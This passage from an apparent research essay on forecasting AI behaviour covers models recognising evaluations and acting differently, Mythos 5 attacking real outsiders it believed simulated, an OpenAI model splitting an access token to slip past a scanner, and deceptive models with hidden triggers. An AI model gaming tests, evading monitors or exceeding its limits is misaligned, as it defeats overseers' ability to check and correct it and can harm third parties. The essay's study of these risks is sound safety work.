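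Suppose the office assistant hides errors in 20% of the reports it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 96% of tests, the company will measure a rate of 0.8% in testing and then see about 20% after release. An assistant that hid errors in 0.8% of reports, both in tests and in real use, would produce the same test result. Running a million more tests would measure the 0.8% more precisely but wouldn't show which assistant the company had.

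AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs in the 100 scenarios based on the July incident, although the two figures may come from different kinds of test.

Counting how often models write that they are being tested can understate how often they could recognise a test. Mythos 5 identified the scenarios as tests of alignment 45% of the time when asked afterwards what they were for. In a separate study of whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from real use when prompted. However, a model that can make this distinction when asked may not do so unprompted while working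 on a task.

### Does awareness change conduct?

A model might notice a test and behave exactly as it would have otherwise, in which case its awareness would not matter to a forecaster. Anthropic has tried to measure the cases where it does matter. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the investigator could connect the model's recognition of a test to a particular choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results from the company's own assessments:

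| Model | Transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures suggest that awareness often affects what models do, but a forecaster would also need to know how it changes their behaviour. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect in Mythos 5.2. A choice shaped by awareness could be a refusal to do something harmful, or merely a remark that the scenario looks artificial. The scores also depend on how well the investigator's tools read the model and on what the judge counts as a substantive choice.

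In reruns of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that models generally did not attack when they suspected a test of alignment. The newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect such a test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. Both explanations could be partly right. A forecaster would need to know how much each contributed, because an improvement from training should last after release, while caution prompted by a test may not.

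Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. An agent that believes its surroundings are simulated may think that nothing it does can hurt anyone. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it attempted the last step of the attack in 32%. It might have behaved better on the real internet. However, the attacks broke its instructions whether or not the targets were real. A belief in simulation is also a poor excuse because it can be wrong, as it was in the July incident, when Mythos 5 held that belief about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI has also found statements of this kind in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use.

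Comparing runs in which a model voiced suspicion of a test with runs in which it did not cannot settle whether suspicion changes its behaviour. Models probably suspect a test most often when a scenario is contrived, so the two groups of runs differ in other ways too, and in some of the runs without voiced suspicion the model will have suspected a test without writing it down. A better experiment would keep the scenario the same and change the suspicion, for instance by altering the model's activations, or change whether the model believes someone is watching. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, AISI found in its December report that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored. That is closer to direct evidence of changed behaviour than any count of voiced suspicions.

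### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of a model's behaviour can lead people to change the model, which can make the forecast wrong. This happens most directly when developers train a model to forecast its own behaviour. The training examples record how the model behaved with its old weights, but training on them changes those weights and may change the behaviour too. If the office assistant used to hide 17% of errors, a developer might train it on that record until it answers "17%" when asked. But training on thousands of examples about hidden errors might also change the rate to 10%, or perhaps 25%, so the answer would be accurate only for the model as it was before training.

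Blandfort and Pawar saw such a shift when they trained models on the models' own records. A developer could repeat the measurement and training, but the forecast and the behaviour are not guaranteed to converge. Training a separate copy to do the forecasting, as Levy and colleagues did, is simpler because it leaves the target model unchanged.

Decisions based on a forecast can also prevent the outcome that would have tested it. Someone who predicted in June 2026 that Mythos 5 would act against outsiders in a fifth of AISI's cyber tests would have been right. If the institute had believed the prediction and disconnected the tests from the internet, the behaviour could not have occurred and the forecast would have looked like a false alarm. The same problem arises when a developer deletes the training examples that a forecast identifies as dangerous. Forecasters can address this by stating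 what the forecast assumes, such as "if the tests keep their internet connection", and scoring it only where that condition holds. The most alarming forecasts then have the fewest chances to be scored, unless someone reproduces the original conditions in a simulation, as AISI did afterwards.

### Which of these errors would more data reduce?

More data reduces errors from wording and setting, provided that it is varied. Suppose a company tests *k* versions of the invoice request with *m* runs of each. If the true rate of concealment has a standard deviation of *s* between versions, the error in the average rate has a variance of

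*s*²/*k* + *v*/(*km*),

where *v* is the average randomness within one version, the mean of *r*(1 − *r*). Suppose that the average rate is 17% and *s* is 20 percentage points. If the company runs a single version 1,000 times, its typical error is still about 20 points. With 100 versions and ten runs of each, which cost the same, the error falls to about 2 points. AISI's use of 100 scenarios, with only a few runs of each, follows this logic.

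Complete records of long tasks should help too, because they show where runs tend to branch and how often a model backtracks. But they can't remove the randomness in which branch a particular run takes.

Running more tests of the same kind does not correct for evaluation awareness or for any bias that simulated tools introduce. Records from real use would help with both, but for a new model they become available only after release, too late for a forecast meant to inform that release. If a forecast leads to changes in the model, data about the old model cannot replace measurements of the new one.

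Data from earlier models also can't rule out an abrupt change in the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its risk assessment. It also acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than the company believes, and that some harmful behaviour may appear only in contexts its tests have not covered. The July incident was a failure of the last kind. A few dozen test runs with faulty instructions and a convincing simulated internet might have been enough to reveal the behaviour, whereas even a thousand more on correctly configured networks with no way out would have revealed very little about it.

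## Does accurate forecasting show that a model can be overseen?

If AISI's researchers had written down before the July tests what they expected each model to do when the permitted route failed, they might have learned how poorly they could predict behaviour under those conditions. Chan, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, suggests that developers and regulators experiment with such exercises, called prediction evaluations. A developer sees a model's results on some tests and predicts its results on others. The score is meant to show how well the developer understands the model.

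### The argument and the procedure

Chan's argument has four premises:

1. After release, a model will face far more situations than anyone can test beforehand.
2. Test results therefore justify releasing it only if the people deciding know how those results carry over to untested situations.
3. Someone who can't predict the model's results on further tests probably can't predict its behaviour in real use either.
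4. A prediction evaluation measures how well a developer can predict results on further tests.

A poor forecasting score should lower trust in a developer's safety claims more than a good score should raise it. Further tests usually resemble the original tests more than real use does. A developer who can't predict the results of further tests is therefore poorly placed to predict how the model will behave in real use, while one who can may still be wrong about it.

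Chan's main example is an imagined regulator that must approve high-risk models before release. Applied to the office assistant, the procedure would go like this:

1. The developer submits the assistant with its initial evaluations, such as results on 200 sales reports.
2. The regulator builds a set of test evaluations. These involve the same category of task but more varied inputs, such as expense claims and payroll records.
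3. The developer works in a monitored setting where it can't run the new tests on the assistant.
4. The regulator describes each test in detail, and the developer predicts whether the assistant will succeed.
5. One of them runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions. If the developer runs them, the regulator has to make sure that it doesn't alter the results to match its predictions.
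6. If the predictions are little better than chance, the regulator may ask for more tests, require closer monitoring, or block release or further training until the developer does better. The response depends on how much harm the assistant could do.

The meaning of the score depends largely on what the developer may do while predicting. Chan suggests describing only some of the tests, or limiting the developer's time, computing power or access to the model, but warns that limits can be so strict that nobody could predict even a well-understood model. If the limits are too loose, a developer who could run the new tests on other models might score fairly well by predicting the cross-model mean, while knowing nothing particular about its own model.

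The number of tests matters too. A developer who guessed the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions would get at least 70% right about 6% of the time. With 100 questions, the chance falls to about 1 in 25,000, provided the answers are independent.

### Predicting a model without understanding it

Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, had already proposed testing developers as well as models. Developers would have to show that they understand what sort of model they have made and why it turned out that way, and the required level of understanding would rise with the model's capabilities. Hubinger worried that a deceptive model would try to pass whatever tests people gave it. Detecting the deception would mean outwitting a capable model, which may be harder than training one that isn't deceptive.

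Hubinger was less worried about tests of capability than about tests of alignment, and returned to the distinction in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). If developers suspect a model of hiding its skill at some task, they can train it on that task, which will push it to use whatever skill it has. No similar training exposes a model that only pretends to be aligned, because pretending already gets the full reward.

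A standard for understanding a model should not favour any one research method, since methods change, and it should demand enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. Hubinger considered using predictions as the standard but doubted that they would demand enough understanding, for two reasons. Developers who can predict a model well on ordinary tasks may not be able to predict it in the cases that matter most, such as whether it will turn on them when it gets the chance. They can also predict a model without understanding it, for example by training a similar model and watching what it does.

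Later research has confirmed the worry about shortcuts, since Hunter and colleagues forecast spillover best by giving other models the same training. This may not matter for ordinary faults. A company that knows its assistant will hide errors in expense claims can check the claims without knowing why the assistant hides them. A similar model is much less useful for predicting deliberate deception, because it might deceive in the same way and pass the same tests. The test results would then match the developer's forecast of good behaviour even though both models were deceptive.

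Hubinger tentatively proposed two other signs of understanding. One is the ability to fix a failure by removing training data alone, which would suggest that the developer knows what the model learned from each part of the data. By that standard, understanding in 2026 was modest. When Chen and colleagues used forecasts to choose which ordinary conversations to delete, GPT-4.1 ended up slightly worse than after random deletion. The other sign is the ability to explain every failure afterward. This is easier to check than a forecast, but it helps only while people can still recover from the failures.

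### Why not simply run more tests?

Chan raises this objection and partly accepts it. A developer unsure about the assistant could test it on expense claims and payroll without predicting anything. If it did well, the developer might be justified in trusting it even if some results were surprising.

But if the developer will run the tests anyway, writing down predictions first takes little effort and adds information. Two developers might each run 100 further tests and find that the assistant hides an error in five. The first had predicted exactly those five, because in each a manager had asked for the figures not to change. The second had expected no failures. Both measured the same failure rate, but only the first can tell customers which requests need checking. More tests also help little with conditions they don't include, such as the faulty instructions in the July incident.

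Chan also worries that accuracy may vary too little to be worth measuring case by case. If everyone predicts badly, a low score doesn't show whether a developer was careless. The frontier models that Chen and colleagues prompted all forecast poorly, but models that were also given weaker models' responses to the same data did much better. Prediction evaluations would probably distinguish developers who collect such evidence from those who don't, even if nobody could predict well by judgement alone.

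### Easy questions and unequal mistakes

A high score means little if the questions are easy, so the regulator needs a baseline. Chan suggests an independent control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and how much computing power was used to train it. A developer who can't beat this group probably doesn't understand how the model's test results generalise. The regulator would also have to include enough tests with uncertain outcomes, because if the control group gets 95% right, even a developer with perfect understanding can score only five percentage points higher.

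An accuracy score also counts all mistakes equally, although some do much more harm than others. If a developer wrongly predicts that the assistant will report errors honestly, a company may publish false accounts. If the developer wrongly predicts that the assistant will hide errors, the company may only waste time on extra checks. A regulator could penalise the more dangerous mistake more heavily, but Chan points out that this rewards developers for exaggerating the danger.

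The Brier score makes the size of this incentive easy to calculate. Let *q* be the developer's real belief that the assistant will hide an error and *p* the probability it reports. If the regulator multiplies the penalty by *w* whenever concealment occurs, the expected penalty is

*wq*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is lowest when

*p* = *wq*/(*wq* + 1 − *q*).

With *w* = 1, this gives *p* = *q*, so a developer does best by reporting the probability they believe. With *w* = 9, a developer who believes the chance is 17% does best by reporting 65%.

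Chan has two suggestions for dealing with exaggeration. The regulator could assess the developer's reasoning as well as its answers, marking down vague or faulty arguments, or it could look for developers who overstate danger across many prediction evaluations. Another option is to leave the scoring rule alone and allow for unequal costs only when deciding what to do. If a missed failure costs nine times as much as a needless delay, holding the assistant back is the cheaper choice whenever

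9*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 10%.

The developer could then report its real estimate of 17%, and the regulator would still act cautiously. This works best if the regulator also runs the tests and scores the forecast. Otherwise the developer could report 9% to get its product approved, without being penalized for lying.

### What a good average can hide

A developer who forecasts more accurately than the control group may still miss the failures that matter most. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were typically close to the real rates, but its forecast for calculator hacking was far too low.

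A regulator can reduce the problem by scoring severe cases separately and building more of them. But some cases may be impossible to build. Hubinger calls these "RSA-2048-style problems", after a number so large that nobody has found its prime factors. A model could in principle behave well until a prompt contained those factors, and testers who didn't know them couldn't write that prompt. A more plausible trigger would be something else that testers can't fake convincingly, such as the model having real control over its own servers.

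For this reason, Hubinger wants any standard to concern the worst case and not depend on one narrow set of situations. Average accuracy on such a set has the same weakness as an ordinary test. If the office assistant hid errors only when it was certain that nobody was checking, its developer could get a perfect score by predicting honest behaviour in every test. Prediction evaluations can reveal many gaps in a developer's understanding, but not this one unless the developer had other evidence, for example from the assistant's training or activations.

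### Predictably bad, harmlessly unpredictable

Whether a model's behaviour can be forecast accurately is separate from whether that behaviour is good. An assistant that hides every error is perfectly predictable, but a company should prefer one that mentions every error in randomly chosen wording that nobody could predict.

An accurate forecast that the assistant will hide every error is a good reason not to use the assistant. This is a problem for anyone who treats predictability as a form of safety, but less so for Chan, whose argument is about how far to trust a developer's evidence. The company needs to know both what the forecast is and whether such forecasts have been accurate.

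Predictability can still make an imperfect assistant much easier to oversee. Suppose the assistant hides an error in 170 of 1,000 reports, and staff have time to check 170. They would catch all the hidden errors if they could predict exactly which reports contain them, but only about 29 if the failures were random.

### Chess moves and the limits of prediction

A more general objection is that nobody can predict what an agent more capable than themselves will do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge tried to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character, and his editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could do it.

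Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move. Its programmers were weaker players, so they couldn't have known the moves in advance, but they knew it would try to win and would usually succeed.

Predicting a chess program's next move is different from predicting whether it will win. Arbital illustrates this with a hypothetical program called RandomBlue. On each turn, an observer gives every legal move a probability of being Deep Blue's choice, and RandomBlue picks at random according to those probabilities. The observer's forecasts of the next move are the same for both programs, yet the observer should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably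 has an advantage the observer missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

The observer could even make perfectly calibrated forecasts without knowing anything about chess. If there are 20 legal moves, giving each a 5% chance guarantees calibration. A regulator who scored only the calibration of next-move forecasts would learn nothing about who was likely to win.

The argument has exceptions. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so no program can surprise them by playing better. A commenter on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether one could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. This is possible in principle, but it amounts to running the program slowly. Developers of language models similarly run a copy of the model in a simulation, which works only if they can reproduce the situation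 closely enough.

The comforting half of the argument also has less clear implications for language models. Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal, and the rules of chess limited it to legal moves. Developers of a language model have to infer its goals from its training and behaviour, and an agent with internet access has many more ways to pursue those goals. Before the July incident, people could easily have predicted that Mythos 5 would try hard to solve its exercise, but its attack on a real developer's project along the way was a harmful surprise.

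It is sometimes possible to predict a capable agent's methods without knowing its final goal. Arbital gives the example of finding superconducting cables in an alien machine. Someone could recognise that the cables were a way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, a developer might expect an agent with almost any long task to look for credentials or wider access, because both are useful for so many purposes. That expectation would at least suggest which of the agent's actions to monitor.

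### Exact actions or staying within limits?

A company doesn't need to know exactly what its assistant will write. It needs to know whether the assistant will stay within certain limits, such as reporting known errors and making no payments without approval. If *L* is the set of all courses of action that respect those limits, the forecast it needs is

P(within limits) = Σ P(*a*), summed over every course of action *a* in *L*.

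This probability can be close to 1 even if no single course of action is likely. Suppose the assistant chooses among 1,000 equally likely reports, 998 of which mention the duplicate invoice. A forecaster who predicts the exact report will be right 0.1% of the time, while one who predicts only that it will mention the invoice will be right 99.8% of the time. Conversely, a forecaster might predict the exact action correctly in 95% of cases and know nothing about the other 5%, which could include every serious failure.

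Oversight therefore needs forecasts of whether a model will stay within limits. Vingean uncertainty about its exact actions doesn't in itself prevent such forecasts, but they can still be hard. For example, none of Blandfort and Pawar's methods forecast well whether an airline agent would break company policy.

The limits also have to cover whole tasks, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked on problems for hours or days. When a scanner blocked it for using an access token, it split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them again later, so that the scanner did not detect the whole token. A forecast that each step would pass the scanner would have been correct but misleading, because the steps together got around the block.

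How accurate the forecast has to be depends on what happens when the model breaks a limit. If it does so at rate *h* over *N* tasks and a monitor catches a share *d* of the violations, the expected number that get through is

*N h* (1 − *d*).

If an assistant does a million tasks with a violation rate of 1 in 10,000, and a monitor catches 90% of violations, the monitor would miss 10 of the expected 100. The company might accept ten misreported invoices that it can correct at the end of the year, but not ten irreversible payments to fraudsters. The company also has to forecast *d*, the share of violations the monitor catches, which would fall if the model learned to avoid the monitor, as OpenAI's did with the scanner.

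### How developers used forecasts in 2026

OpenAI's tests before this model's internal release missed several new kinds of failure. Because only a limited group of staff had access and the company was monitoring them, it could pause access, turn the failures into new tests and add a monitor that follows the whole task before restoring limited access. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers must also be able to intervene. Relying on intervention reduces the need for accurate forecasts, but it works only if the company can notice and survive the first failures.

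OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) groups the company's methods under three headings: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Deployment simulation, which produces explicit forecasts, comes under the second heading, so forecasting is one of several sources of evidence.

OpenAI has also begun to track how far its safety tests differ from real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real tasks. All six models they studied did worse in the tests, so forecasts based on the tests would have been too pessimistic, which is less harmful than being too optimistic.

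The error may not stay in that direction, though. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it what the test was for changed the rate substantially, and a false description had the opposite effect from a true one. The gaps were largest in the models whose outputs most often misstated the test's purpose. A later model that correctly inferred the purpose might do better in tests than in real use. If Hsu and Arnesen's comparison becomes routine, OpenAI will have an ongoing record of how well its tests predict behavior, which is much of what Chan wanted developers to collect.

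Anthropic uses looser forecasts. Its August 2026 risk report argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that would affect their behaviour generally. It supports this with separate claims based on experience with earlier models, how its models were trained, and tests of the current ones. Forecasters elsewhere use much the same kinds of evidence. But nobody can give Anthropic's claims a Brier score, because "unlikely" and "very unlikely" have no agreed numerical meaning and it is hard to confirm that no undiscovered problem exists. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings has risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, but without numbers, readers can't tell how large that change is.

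METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of these judgements in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions when the company checked it. Reviewers who have only the company's own account can find gaps in its argument, but they can't test its predictions against new results.

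METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI systems would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two well-informed groups could thus disagree about whether the models had reached a level meant to trigger more caution, even though they agreed about the risk.

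### Looking at the training run

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) proposes giving outsiders evidence from earlier in a model's development. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It argues that a scheming model will escape detection only if the model is good at choosing when to misbehave and people understand its reasoning too poorly to form good hypotheses about what it would do in other situations. The argument therefore depends partly on people's ability to forecast the model's behavior, though the proposal doesn't include a forecasting test.

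Apollo worries that signs of scheming may appear during training and then disappear from view. A developer who sees a worrying chain of reasoning might add examples of nicer reasoning and continue training. Each repair may be sensible, but after enough of them the developer may have selected a model that only looks good. Someone who tested only the finished model would not see the earlier signs or the repairs.

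The proposal describes three kinds of assessment:

| Assessment | What outsiders examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Saved versions of the model from during training | Competitors could learn from large amounts of its reasoning |
| Data inspections | Training examples, tasks, rewards and the model's attempts | A few sentences could reveal valuable methods |
| Process reviews | What the developer noticed during training and how it responded | Nobody knows how much repair is too much |

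Apollo thinks developers could start running outsiders' tests on their own saved checkpoints right away, and try data inspections first on old or very short stretches of training. Much of this work could happen during training, so it need not delay a release. An assessor could also ask the developer to forecast each checkpoint's results before running the tests. This would produce many scored forecasts about one model, including some from just after the developer had tried to fix a problem.

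Later in the year, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out what a developer should be able to claim with confidence about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' safeguards:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while staff were using it.
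- Monitors would detect reasoning about it.

These claims concern a limit the model must not cross and whether people would notice if it did, so none of them requires anyone to predict the model's exact actions. Two are about the past, and assessors can check them against records. The claims about the model's tendency and the monitors extend to situations that haven't happened yet, so they could be wrong even if the records are complete.

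Some outside assessors have since gained the access to investigate such claims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, studying models during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the other participants. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the project that is probably closest to Chan's question, a six-week study that will investigate how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

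### Is there a required accuracy?

It is unclear whether any developer or regulator requires forecasts to reach a set accuracy before a model is released. Chan doesn't define "good" performance and thinks the standard might differ between a developer's internal exercise and a regulator's test. Apollo's July proposal doesn't set a figure either.

A single figure for all models would make little sense, because an error that is tolerable for one use may be disastrous for another. One could instead work backwards from the number of failures that people are willing to accept. If *M* is the largest acceptable number of uncaught violations, a forecast rate *h* can be too low by at most a factor of

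*k* = *M* / [*N h* (1 − *d*)].

In the earlier example, the company expected 10 of its assistant's violations to get past the monitor. If it could accept 50, it could tolerate a forecast that was too low by a factor of 5. If the forecast were too low by a factor of 1.5, the median error in OpenAI's simulations, about 15 violations would get past. If it were too low by a factor of 21, as with calculator hacking, 210 would. The company would therefore need to know how often forecasts for this kind of behaviour have been too low by more than a factor of 5, which can't be worked out from the median error.
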